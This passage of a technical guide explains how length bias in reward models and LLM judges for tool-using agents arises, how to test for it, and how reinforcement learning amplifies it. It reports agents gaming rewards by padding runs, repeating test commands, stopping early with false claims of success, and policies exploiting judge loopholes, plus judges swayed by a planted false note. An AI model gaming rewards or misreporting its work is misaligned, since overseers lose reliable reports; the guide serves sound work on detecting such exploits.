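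Step counts can also misrepresent how much work an agent did. Grok-4.20 ran an average of 115 operations in about 10 commands. Nearly half of Gemini-3.1-Pro's commands ended only because they hit the shell tool's time limit, which added steps to the record but no work.

### How pooled data can reverse the lesson

Suppose a developer has 200 labelled runs, half on easy tasks and half on hard ones. The numbers below are invented.

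| Tasks | Short runs that succeed | Long runs that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 2 of 20 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 66 of 100 (66%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Long runs succeed more often than short runs on both easy and hard tasks, yet short runs succeed more often overall. This is Simpson's paradox. It happens here because 80 of the 100 short runs are on easy tasks, where most attempts succeed.

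A reward that fits the pooled data using length alone gives a short run 0.66 and a long run 0.42. On a hard task, the agent then gains 0.24 in reward by stopping early, while its chance of success falls from 30% to 10%. Half of the 200 tasks are easy. If the success rates in the table held whatever the agent chose, always stopping early would complete 90 tasks and always continuing would complete 120. The runs in the data completed 108.

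Task difficulty is hard to predict in advance, which limits how well a real reward model could learn to allow for it from the task description. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 bugs that none of the 19 agents fixed, although each fix needed at most ten changed lines in a single file and human annotators had expected it to take under an hour. On two other collections of coding runs, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted failure from the bug report and repository name, with AUROCs of only 0.598 and 0.616. A predictor given the failure rate of the agent's other attempts at the same task reached 0.945 and 0.974. If a reward model can't infer difficulty from the description, it can use length as a proxy.

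Training on pairs of runs does not remove the problem. If the developer pairs successes with failures from anywhere in the table and ignores pairs of equal length, the shorter run is the success in 73% of pairs. If both runs must come from tasks of the same difficulty, the longer run is the success in 75%. Training therefore pushes the reward to favor shorter runs under the first method and longer runs under the second.

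### Check 1: predict the label from length alone

The easiest check is to train a small model to predict the label from a run's length alone, then measure how well it does. The label is whether the run came from the expert or the agent for demonstrations, and success or failure for labelled runs. Useful inputs are the number of steps, the number of tokens and the time taken, because these can correlate with the label in different directions. The model should be able to fit nonlinear relationships, since very short and very long runs may both fail. The developer should test it on tasks that were not in its training data.

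In the invented data, predicting success for every short run gives an AUROC of 0.62. If the full reward model scores only slightly higher on the same runs, length may account for much of its performance.

The check can also include how each run ended. Across the five models in DeployBench, 59 of the 161 runs that the agent ended itself succeeded (37%), compared with 2 of the 29 that hit the step limit. A reward trained on such data could learn to treat a stop action as a sign of success, even though most runs that ended with one failed.

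This check needs no new runs and takes minutes, but a single score for the whole dataset can hide cues that cancel out. If one agent's failures are long and another's are short, length may look harmless overall while predicting the outcome well for each agent. A single score can also overstate the effect of length. In *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent* (2026), the length of an agent's conclusion correlated with a judge's scores, but length explained little once the researchers controlled for the model, task type and code repository. Some models wrote longer conclusions than others. The developer should therefore repeat the check separately for each agent.

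If a reward scores unfinished runs, its training data also needs a check on where the runs were cut, because cutting every run at a quarter of its length reveals the run's final length. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested a published failure predictor that had used such cuts. It scored 0.63 at the quarter mark but only 0.57 when runs were cut after a fixed number of turns, even though it saw a similar amount of each run. Predicting from final length alone scored 0.61.

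### Check 2: compare runs on the same task

The next step is to repeat the length-only test within tasks, ideally on several runs by the same agent. A pooled AUROC barely measures whether length predicts success within a task, because nearly all of its comparisons are between different tasks. In the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, fewer than 0.07% of the success–failure pairs came from the same agent on the same task.

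In one example, an agent attempted two bugs ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run the failure rate for its bug scores 0.90 on the pooled runs. It cannot distinguish two runs on the same bug, so it scores exactly 0.5 within each bug.

To get a within-task score, the developer calculates the AUROC for each task and averages the results, weighting each task by its number of success–failure pairs. If each difficulty level in the invented data is treated as one task, the AUROC for preferring short runs drops from 0.62 to 0.43. A score below 0.5 means that successful runs tend to be longer than failed runs on the same task.

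The cost lies in the repeated runs, because a task is useful only if it produces both outcomes. With a success rate of q and r attempts, the chance of that is

1 − qʳ − (1 − q)ʳ.

A task that the agent solves 10% of the time has a 27% chance of producing both a success and a failure in three attempts, and a 65% chance in ten. Real collections can leave most tasks unusable because they lack one of the two outcomes. *ScienceIDE* (2026) reports both outcomes within three attempts for 28.0% of its combinations of model and task. Ten attempts at each SWE-bench task produced both for 40.6% of tasks with one model and 34.8% with another.

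Tasks that the agent never solves drop out, and these may include those where it always stops too soon. Weak cues are also hard to detect in small samples. With 142 usable tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could reliably detect only departures from 0.5 of about 0.054 or more. Using one run from each of several agents is cheaper, but it brings back the differences between agents that complicate Mehtiyev and Assunção's result.

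### Check 3: match successes and failures by length

If length still predicts the label within tasks, the developer can pair each success with a failure on the same task that took about as many steps. The reward then has to be learned from something other than length. *SkillFlow* (2026) gives a natural example with four attempts at one bug. The two successes took 14 and 16 steps, and the two failures took 16 and 17. Both successful runs edited the code, checked the result or corrected a faulty edit. The failed runs kept searching and viewing files without making a successful edit.

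Matching discards a lot of data. The invented table yields 16 pairs of short runs and 2 of long runs on easy tasks, and 2 pairs of short runs and 24 of long runs on hard tasks. These 44 pairs use 88 of the 200 runs. A less wasteful option is to keep pairs of unequal length but sample them so that the longer run does not win too often. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) balances its data this way for single responses and also adds a length penalty when it trains the reward model.

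Matched pairs can also remove useful information from the training data. On the support desk, a 12-step run cannot have completed a refund that takes 22 steps, and a good reward should give it a lower score for the missing work. If every comparison is between runs of equal length, the data contain fewer examples of this kind. The data also don't cover runs longer than any in the set, so the reward may still give high scores to extreme padding. Matched pairs therefore work better as part of the training data, and as a separate test set, than as all of the training data.

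### Check 4: add early failures and long successes

The last check is to count failures in which the agent stopped early and successes that took a long time, because collection methods tend to leave out both. Without them, the training data has few examples of short runs that deserve a low score and little evidence that persistence can lead to success.

Many developers already have failed runs but discard them. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that SWE-smith, a large collection of coding runs, lost about 61% of its runs because its developers kept only the successes. The most useful failed runs are short ones in which the agent confidently reports success. In DeployBench, agents ended 102 of their 181 failed runs themselves, and in 60 of those they reported that the setup had succeeded.

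Developers can also create examples of early failure by cutting a successful run before the hard stage and adding a stop action with a confident summary. They have to vary the summaries, or the reward may learn to recognise the wording, and avoid other giveaways, like the holding messages in Mohammadi's planted stops.

Long successful runs take more work to collect, because the developer has to let runs continue and then confirm that they succeeded. An easier first step is to stop filtering them out. For example, a team that uses *SlimSearcher*'s method could train the agent on the most efficient correct run and the reward on all the correct runs, including those with detours and recoveries.

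These additions can create a new cue if their proportions are wrong. A large batch of artificial early stops would train the reward to associate short runs with failure, which would push the agent toward padding. The developer should repeat the length-only and within-task checks on the final dataset. But these checks cover only the agents that produced the data, and a trained agent may stop at points where none of them did.

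## Testing a judge for preferences about length

A prompted judge has no labelled dataset that a developer could check for length cues, so the developer has to test whether it favours long or short runs by giving it runs of known quality and recording its verdicts. The same tests apply to a trained reward model, which may favour longer or shorter runs even if its data looked balanced.

### Shortcuts on long runs

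A judge can rate a long run without following the work in it, for example by assuming that more activity means more help. Wang and colleagues found this pattern with Plan-RewardBench, the set of paired tool-using runs from *Aligning Agents via Planning*. When a request needed no tools, judges often preferred an agent that made unnecessary calls to one that simply answered, as if "more tool usage equals more helpfulness". After a tool error, they tended to reward any retry, even an exact repeat of the failed call. The researchers found both patterns by reading the judges' mistakes, which does not show how common the patterns are.

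For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. Neutral steps included redundant restatements. The strongest proprietary and open judges both overused the "correct" label and often gave it to neutral steps. If a developer adds up such a judge's step scores, padding a run with redundant steps raises the total.

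The same study used step labels to pick the best of eight attempts at a question. With each of five models, choosing the run with the most correct steps did about 4 to 8 percentage points worse than choosing the run with the highest share of correct steps. But using the share can favour runs that quit early. The weakest agent in the study tended to give up early on difficult tasks, which limited its mistakes and raised its share of correct steps.

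Extra checking is also weak evidence of success. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that coding agents set to a higher reasoning effort did more checking in both successful and failed runs. In one case, the lower-effort run passed, while the maximum-effort run did more checking but also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a commit that the task required it to keep.

Another shortcut is to rely on the final summary, as the judges in Advani's study did when they rated false successes above honest failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of those judges scored the false successes higher by an average of 0.27 to 0.36.

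In Plan-RewardBench, when a user changed a request partway through, weak judges often credited the agent for carrying out the original plan. A judge that misses a changed requirement may also miss a skipped stage, because skipping a stage leaves no failed step in the run.

### Getting worse with length, and preferring it

Plan-RewardBench contains 1,171 pairs of runs. Both runs in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools, and the judge has to pick the better one. About 70% of the runs are ordinary attempts by agents. The rest contain planted faults, such as a dropped budget limit or a false claim to have used a tool.

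A panel of language models scored the runs, and a pair entered the benchmark only if a separate comparison confirmed which run was better. The benchmark therefore largely measures a judge's agreement with other language models. Two people also judged a sample of 291 pairs and mostly agreed with each other, which gives some reason to trust the labels.

The best judge picked the right run 70.0% of the time. Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs under 4,000 tokens (word fragments that language models process) but fell sharply beyond 32,000, where several judges did worse than guessing. Judges that compared two runs at once declined most steeply, probably because their inputs contained both runs. The longest single run was under 30,000 tokens and most were far shorter, so probably few inputs exceeded 32,000 and some of the lowest scores may be noise.

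The results differ when runs are grouped by number of turns instead of amount of text. Judges averaged 60.2% on runs of one to five turns, 71.8% at 16 to 20 turns and 65.8% beyond 30. Reward models that score one run at a time dropped to 52.0% beyond 30 turns. The amount of text may therefore affect a prompted judge more than the number of steps does. But the mix of tasks also changes with length, because most requests that need no tools produce very short runs.

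These figures don't measure a preference for long runs, because Wang and colleagues balanced the lengths within pairs. In the hardest planning group, for example, the better runs averaged 6,523 tokens and the worse ones 6,554. A judge could gain or lose little by favouring the longer run, so the fall in accuracy shows that judges become worse at telling good runs from bad ones.

A judge that guesses on long runs adds noise to the reward, which slows learning but does not by itself favour more steps or fewer, while a judge that prefers length gives the agent a consistent way to raise its score. The evidence for such a preference in Plan-RewardBench comes from the unnecessary tool calls, not from the accuracy curve.

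Newer judges can handle much longer inputs. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split 305 computer tasks into subgoals and gave judges whole runs, averaging about 145,000 tokens per task. The best judge was right 94.1% of the time about whether the agent had completed a subgoal, close to the human figure of 95.6%.

The judge did much worse than people at recognising whether a step made progress, which it would need to do to tell useful work from padding. Its agreement score was 74.7 out of 100, against 94.1 for people. It also scored 61.9 against 91.6 on whether a subgoal was feasible, and called only 5.1% of subgoals infeasible, compared with 15.3% for people. A judge with this bias could mistake an agent that rightly gave up for one that stopped too soon.

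### Reward models that err in both directions

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions. For each question they prepared a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a longer version of the correct answer (477 words). They then measured how often each model preferred each correct version to the incorrect answer. A model with no length bias should do so equally often for both versions.

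All five models showed a bias. The oldest model did no better than chance when the two answers had similar lengths, but it usually chose the correct answer when that answer was longer. A test in which the correct answer was always longer would have made this model look competent.

Several newer models had the opposite bias. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove a preference for wordy answers, and the models sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a longer correct one. A similar correction for agents could cause a reward model to rank a run that stops early and confidently above a longer run that succeeds.

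Fein and colleagues reduced both biases without retraining. They averaged the model's internal activations over the long correct answers and over the short ones, and took the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. For each new answer with activation h, they then used

h − (p · h)p,

which removes the part of the activation that lies along p. This narrowed the gap between long and short answers without lowering accuracy. It requires access to the model's activations, which a developer using a commercial judge usually lacks, and the experiment covered single answers, not runs.

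### The cut-and-pad test

A developer can test an agent judge for both biases by altering runs that are known to be correct. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) provides software for this. Its early_termination alteration cuts a run at its midpoint, and step_pad adds redundant repeated steps. Each altered run is paired with its correct original, so nobody has to label the pairs. The software shows the judge each pair in both orders and records how often the judge prefers the longer run in the padded pairs. The reported results cover only text answers and one small judge, so they do not show how judges treat agent runs.

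To test for premature stopping, the developer needs to adapt the method:

1. Collect successful runs with a verified outcome, covering several tasks and a range of lengths.
2. Cut one copy just before the hard step, wherever that falls, and end it with a stop action and a confident summary.
3. Pad a second copy with repeated steps before its final message, leaving the rest unchanged.
4. Cut a third copy before the hard step and pad it back to the original number of steps.
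5. Compare each copy with its original in both orders, and record how often the judge prefers the copy.

The cut copy needs a confident summary because a holding message, like the one in Mohammadi's planted stops, makes it obvious that the run ended early. In a rerun, the step-by-step judge flagged 44 of 50 planted stops but only 6 of 13 runs in which a real agent had stopped early. In the seven it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then replied as if the case were resolved.

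The cut copy alone cannot reveal every bias, because it is both shorter and worse than the original, so a judge that simply favours long runs will get every comparison right. The table shows how often idealised judges would prefer each copy if they had to choose and every copy had an equally confident summary.

| What the judge relies on | Cut copy | Padded copy | Cut copy padded to original length |
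|---|---|---|---|
| Completed work | 0% | 50% or less | 0% |
| More steps | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Fewer steps | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| The final summary | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both runs completed the task, so the first judge may prefer the padded copy up to half the time. If it also penalizes waste, it will choose the original more often. For a judge that scores single runs, the developer can run the same test by recording the change in score between each original and its copies.

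*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) applies the same logic to written reasoning, pairing long correct answers with short wrong ones and the reverse. Developers can also use unaltered runs. Successful runs on the computer tasks in *AJ-Bench* were usually shorter, so Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected long successes and short failures for those tasks.

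### Paired discrimination

When a judge labels single runs as faulty or sound, the share of faults it catches can be misleading, since a judge that flags everything catches them all. Mohammadi's remedy is paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged.

A judge that cannot tell faulty runs from clean ones has a Δ of 0, and a perfect judge has a Δ of 1. In Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, a judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged every planted early stop, but it also flagged 34% of the clean originals, so its Δ was 0.66. A smaller judge flagged 397 of 400 runs. It caught 99% of the faults, but its Δ was about 0.

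The step-by-step judge caught all 200 faults of the four hidden types, which leave the reply unchanged, and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. It had a Δ of 1 on the hidden faults.

For a worked example, suppose a developer takes 100 successful refund runs and makes a cut copy of each. The judge flags 70 of the copies and 20 of the originals, so Δ = 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. To see how precise this is, the developer counts the pairs in which the two verdicts differ. Say the judge flags only the copy in 55 pairs and only the original in 5. The standard error is then

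√[(0.55 + 0.05 − 0.50²) / 100] ≈ 0.059,

and the 95% confidence interval is 0.50 ± 1.96 × 0.059, or about 0.38 to 0.62. With a quarter as many pairs and the same proportions, the interval would be twice as wide, from about 0.27 to 0.73.

Detecting a mild preference takes a similar number of runs. If a judge prefers the padded copy in 62 of 100 pairs, the interval is about 52% to 72%, which is evidence of a preference for length. The same rate in 50 pairs gives an interval of about 49% to 75%, so the result could still be chance. The developer should count the two orders of a pair as one observation, since they involve the same runs, and group several cuts of one run together.

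An observed error rate of zero also has a margin of error. For zero false alarms in n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 3.6% for Mohammadi's judge. At that rate, almost half of the judge's flags would be wrong if 5% of real runs were faulty.

### Comparing the remedies

Judging each pair of runs in both orders and averaging the verdicts removes a preference for whichever run comes first. It does not remove length bias, because a judge that favours the longer run will choose it in either position.

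Repeated text is easy to remove before the judge sees it. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) replaces tool output that duplicates an earlier step with a short reference to that step. This shortens long records and exposes crude padding, but an agent can still pad with lookups that return new, irrelevant text.

In Mohammadi's tests, a judge that saw every step but was told to assess only the reply had a Δ of 0.69 on the four hidden fault types. Telling it to check each step raised Δ to 1. Taking a majority vote over three samples tripled the cost without a measurable gain, because the samples mostly missed the same faults.

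Advani's results on less artificial failures are far weaker. Advani used five prompts to test whether five judges could distinguish false claims of success from real successes. The table gives their AUROC, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| What the judge saw or had to do | Average of five judges | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 0.529 | 0.576 |
| Whole run without the closing message | 0.560 | 0.640 |
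| Whole run with a five-point checklist | 0.529 | 0.576 |
| User requests and tool outputs only | 0.545 | 0.605 |
| Whole run, turn by turn | 0.519 | 0.590 |

Hiding the agent's closing message helped most, though only slightly, and it made one of the five judges worse. Checklists and turn-by-turn instructions made almost no difference on average. Giving three of the judges the full task specification raised none of them above 0.632, so missing task information does not explain the failures.

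The two studies used different judges and different kinds of errors. Mohammadi's runs followed a fixed six-step procedure, so the judge could find most planted errors by comparing the run with the written rules. Advani's runs came from agents that had made their own errors on varied tasks. Those runs are closer to what a reward has to score, so a perfect result on planted errors should count as a minimum requirement.

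In Advani's study, a simple classifier based on word frequencies did better than any judge, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks outside its training data. But it needs labelled runs, and its AUROC fell below 0.70 when it moved between airline and retail tasks. Rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style also changed its verdict in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, which an agent could learn to exploit in training.

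The largest gains come from checking what the agent changed. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that the text of a run may not contain the decisive evidence about files or program state. On the refund desk, the payment system's records would show no refund for either run A or run C, no matter how confident the summary was or how many checks the run included. In *OpenComputer* (2026), hand-written code that read the state of each application agreed with people on 113 of 120 runs, while a language-model judge working from the run and its screenshots agreed on 95.

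When nobody can write such code for every task, a judge with tools can inspect the state. Shi and colleagues replayed each run's actions to rebuild its final state, then let judges query the database or open the files. They measured the judges by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed successes and failures counted as successes. The judges with tools averaged 0.72, which was 0.13 higher than judges that only read the run.

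In an example from *VeriCUA* (2026), an agent recorded three clips when the user had asked for one video. A verifier that read the application's stored media found the error, but two other judges passed the run. A separate system, also called *VeriCUA* (2026), sends any check that the judge cannot settle to a second model, which inspects the live environment and returns only its findings. A long inspection therefore adds little to what the judge has to read.

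If the environment is no longer available, the tool outputs may be enough to reconstruct its final state. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reapplies each successful tool result to work out the contents of a shopping cart. A judge then handles only what cannot be determined from the reconstruction. Checking the final state can still miss faults along the way, such as a correct refund issued without the required eligibility check, so it works best when the steps are checked too.

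A judge may not use the evidence it has access to. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four judges tools and the full run, then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. Adding the note reversed up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. In most of the reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

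The note had roughly half as much effect when it appeared as one of the agent's own turns, and on four of the five datasets a false report of failure did more damage than a false report of success. An agent's confident summary is therefore probably less persuasive than an expert's opinion, but the judge should still inspect the final state before it sees that summary. To see whether the judge still prefers runs that stop early, the developer can repeat the cut-and-pad test in this order, restoring each copy's environment to match its steps.

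## Training against the reward and watching for length drift

A reward can pass every test before training and still fail during training. The tests use existing runs, but an agent in training produces new runs and repeats the kinds that score best. So a preference for length that changes few test results can still determine most of what the agent does.

### How a small preference grows

Many training methods subtract a KL penalty, which increases as the agent's policy moves away from its starting version. A coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that earns the most reward after the penalty:

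new probability of a run ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β).

Because the reward appears in an exponent, a fixed difference in reward multiplies the odds of one run against another. If padding adds 0.1 to a run's reward, it multiplies that run's odds by 2.7 when β is 0.1 and by 148 when β is 0.02.

Suppose that at the start of training, the support-desk agent attempts the hard stage in 85% of runs, stops early in 10% and pads in 5%. The average rewards are still 0.48, 0.6 and 0.7, respectively. The table treats the choice among these as a single decision and keeps the agent's success rate on the hard stage fixed at 40%.

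| Policy | Stops early (A) | Attempts hard stage (B) | Pads (C) | Average steps | Refunds completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 85% | 5% | 21.5 | 34% |
| β = 0.1 | 20% | 52% | 28% | 22.7 | 21% |
| β = 0.05 | 18% | 14% | 68% | 26.9 | 6% |
| β = 0.02 | 1% | under 0.1% | 99% | 31.7 | about 0% |

Early stopping doubles at first, then nearly disappears as the agent switches to padding, which scores slightly higher. At β = 0.1 the agent completes over a third fewer refunds, but the average run is only about one step longer, so a developer who watched only average length would probably miss the problem.

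Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce different policies.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, can magnify small gaps in another way. It samples several attempts at each task, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, but a judge gives the four longer ones 0.62 and the four shorter ones 0.60. After the division, the longer runs get about +0.94 and the shorter ones −0.94, the same as if they had scored 1 and 0. A tiny preference for length can therefore affect training as much as a difference between success and failure, when nothing else about the attempts changes the judge's scores.

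### A discriminator that ranked the policy above the experts

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* measures this growth directly. Its method, PARED, learns a reward from demonstrations using a short list of features, so a developer can read each feature's weight. GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstration answers, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own discriminator, which used eight features: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a judge, the shares of five topics, and length.

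Both discriminators gave length a positive weight. Going from 574 to 1,480 tokens multiplied the odds of an "expert" verdict by about 11 for adults and 8 for children, counting only the terms for length and its square. (The discriminators also used products of length and other features, which change the exact effect.)

The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on the demonstrations. They froze the discriminators in one run and kept refitting them on the model's recent answers in the other.

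| Measure | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length, first 50 training steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Mean length, last 50 training steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Held-out AUC near the end | 0.076 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Win rate when length was not a feature | 83.7% | 84.6% |

An AUROC (also called AUC) of 0.076 means that the discriminator rated the policy's answer as more expert-like than the expert's in about 92% of pairs, even though the demonstrations averaged only 532 tokens. The policy's answers were already longer than the experts' when training began, and the terms for length and squared length rose with every extra token.

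A language model judged each pair of answers in both orders, and the win rates exclude ties. Fine-tuning alone had reached 79.0%, so reinforcement learning on the frozen reward made the model worse. A bias toward long answers in the judge cannot explain this result, because the longer answers lost. Removing length from the features brought the two methods within a point of each other, which suggests that length caused the damage.

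When training started from the original model instead of the fine-tuned one, length did not grow in this way under a frozen reward, even with a positive weight on length. A direct comparison of the frozen and refitted versions was inconclusive. A plausible reason for the difference between the two starting models is that the fine-tuned model already resembled the experts in most respects. Its initial AUC was 0.52, compared with 0.83 for the original model, so it had little left to gain except through length.

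These experiments used single answers with no tools, so the results may not carry over to agents. Refitting pulls the policy's length towards the experts'. For an agent, that should discourage padding, but expert runs often leave out the detours that a weaker agent needs, so refitting could also encourage premature stopping. A judge that reads the whole run can see how long it is, so length can rarely be removed from the features. An AUC near 0.5 does not prove that the policy matches the experts well. In the refitted run, the distance between the policy's features and the experts' roughly tripled during training.

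### Agents that repeat tests to satisfy a judge

Padding has also appeared in tool-using agents. In *Lean4AgenticRL*, Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents on test results plus a score for each stage of the work. A language-model judge sets part of the stage score, and one condition it can check is whether the agent made repeated attempts to fix and retry. An agent can satisfy that condition by running the same test command several times.

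To prevent this, the researchers wrote programs that detect repeated commands, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. A flagged step gets a reward of −1 or less. The programs never add reward, so the agent cannot increase its reward by exploiting them.

When the researchers removed this penalty and repeated a 30-step training run, the agent issued 66.8% more repeated commands than the untrained model. With the penalty, it issued almost none. Removing the penalty also raised the number of tool calls by 18.7% and reduced the share of bugs solved from 56.0% to 49.4%. The untrained model had solved 44.0%, so the agent still improved without the penalty, and its success rate alone would not have revealed the increase in repeated commands.

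Giving the judge a small weight would not have solved the problem. When every attempt in a group fails the tests, the test result is the same for all of them, so their rewards differ only in the stage score and the penalty. Dividing by the standard deviation restores those differences to full size, even though the stage score has a weight of only 0.2 against 1 for the test result.

*CriticSearch* (2025) describes a similar problem in search agents. A critic model that was too weak gave high scores to poor searches, so the agent learned to make redundant searches. The KL divergence from the starting policy kept rising until training collapsed.

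### The closest reports of early stopping

The closest reports of early stopping each cover only part of the setting considered here, a tool-using agent trained on a learned reward. They make early stopping plausible for such agents but don't estimate how often it occurs.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small language model on competition mathematics with process rewards alone. Under one reward model, which scored a solution by its worst step, the reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no mistakes for the reward model to penalise.

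In a test before training, making solutions wordier changed this reward model's scores by only −0.01 on average. The test included no answers that ended before any mathematics. The cut copies described earlier would be a closer check for agents.

The same policy and training algorithm produced elaborate but wrong solutions, rather than near-empty answers, under a second reward model that used the score of the final step. The reward passed 0.8 while accuracy never rose above about 4%. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

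Multi-turn systems can also end up taking fewer turns. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) studies agents that work on a problem together. Some agents became lazy, returning nothing or copying another agent's response, and these runs had fewer turns throughout the first 20 training steps. The researchers tried to fix this by scoring each turn with the same reward model that had led to one-sentence answers for Tiwari and colleagues. The laziness persisted, and training collapsed after 30 steps. The learned reward did not cause the laziness, which was present before the reward was introduced.

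*FrameThinker* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting frames over several turns, and it tested a bonus for taking more turns. The average number of turns rose above three, then collapsed at around training step 270, and the model began ending runs quickly with a random answer. A version that gave the bonus only under certain conditions collapsed at around step 170. The bonus was a hand-written rule, not a learned reward, but the result shows that a steady rise in turns can suddenly reverse.

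### Predicting which flaw training will find

A judge may have several flaws, and an agent can learn only from those it happens to trigger. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, use this to predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. They define a flaw's exposure as the number of rewarded examples it should produce in each training step:

exposure = responses per step × how often the policy produces the pattern × how often the judge accepts it.

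The researchers trained a small model on mathematics with a judge as the only reward. The experiment used 14 kinds of worthless answer that some judges accept, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The untrained model produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at different rates.

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only 6 of the 12. The policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 rewarded responses per step. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, one with higher exposure and the other with a higher value on one of exposure's two factors. The policy exploited the pattern with higher exposure first in all six.

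A developer could apply the same calculation to an agent. Suppose each training step uses 256 runs. The agent stops early with a confident summary in 5% of them, and the judge accepts 60% of those, which gives an exposure of 7.7. The agent pads in 1% of runs, and the judge accepts 90% of those, which gives 2.3. Premature stopping should appear first, even though the judge accepts a larger share of the padded runs. The developer could estimate the acceptance rates from runs like those in the cut-and-pad test, and use a few hundred runs by the starting agent to estimate roughly how often it produces each behavior.

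The prediction covers only the first exploit. In several runs, a second pattern later replaced the first, and the judge accepted the second more often. In the refund table, early stopping likewise rises before padding takes over.

In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited a flaw on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On a hard problem, few attempts earn any reward, so GRPO gives each accepted exploit about 2.6 times the weight it would have on an easy one. The first signs of an exploit should therefore appear on the agent's hardest tasks.

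Lyu and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts on single answers. Agents are likely to produce false reports of success much more often than a model produces a stray bracket. Such reports were already common in DeployBench, where nobody had trained the agents against a judge.

### Corrections that move the problem elsewhere

Blocking one flaw may delay exploitation only briefly. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the winning pattern in two repeated runs, the policy exploited another pattern 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the first.

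Before training a policy, developers can vary the lengths in the reward model's training data, add adversarial examples or change the model's architecture, but length bias often reappears when the policy trains against the reward. Developers therefore need to monitor length during training too, and recalibrate the reward if runs get longer without better results.

Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, offer a correction for process rewards. They found that reward models for mathematics gave higher scores to longer steps even when the extra text only repeated or reworded the original. Their method replaces a step's score r with

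r·σ(b) − c·σ(b) − αℓ,

where ℓ is the step's length in tokens and the developer sets the constants c and α. A second model, the bias estimator, produces b from a noisy version of the step. The noise makes it harder for the estimator to use the content, so it relies more on length and style. The function σ converts b to a number between 0 and 1.

The two models train together. One part of the training objective pushes the correlation between r and length towards zero, and a second strengthens the correlation between b and length. A third keeps r·σ(b) consistent with labels that show whether each step is correct.

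The formula does not guarantee that a longer step gets a lower score. Its first two terms equal (r − c)·σ(b), so a larger σ(b) lowers the score only if r is below c. Training also allows b to fall as steps get longer. A developer who uses the method should plot the corrected scores against length to check its effect.

To test the correction, Zheng and colleagues had the reward model choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. With solutions from Llama-3-70B, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 61.5%, and the average length of the chosen solution fell from 440 to 258 tokens. A length penalty alone raised accuracy to 58.2% and cut the average length to 398 tokens. For two weaker models, the correction raised accuracy by only about one point. In a reinforcement learning trial, the corrected reward also produced shorter, more accurate answers.

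Reducing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to maximize a reward model's score minus a length penalty. They tested three penalty sizes, including zero, with four training runs for each. As the penalty increased, the results changed as follows.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
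| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence predicts correctness (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who tracked only that and length would have called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, trivia accuracy and confidence stayed at the untrained model's level, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. A similar penalty on an agent could remove run C's redundant checks but leave its confident summary, which would make run C the same as run A.

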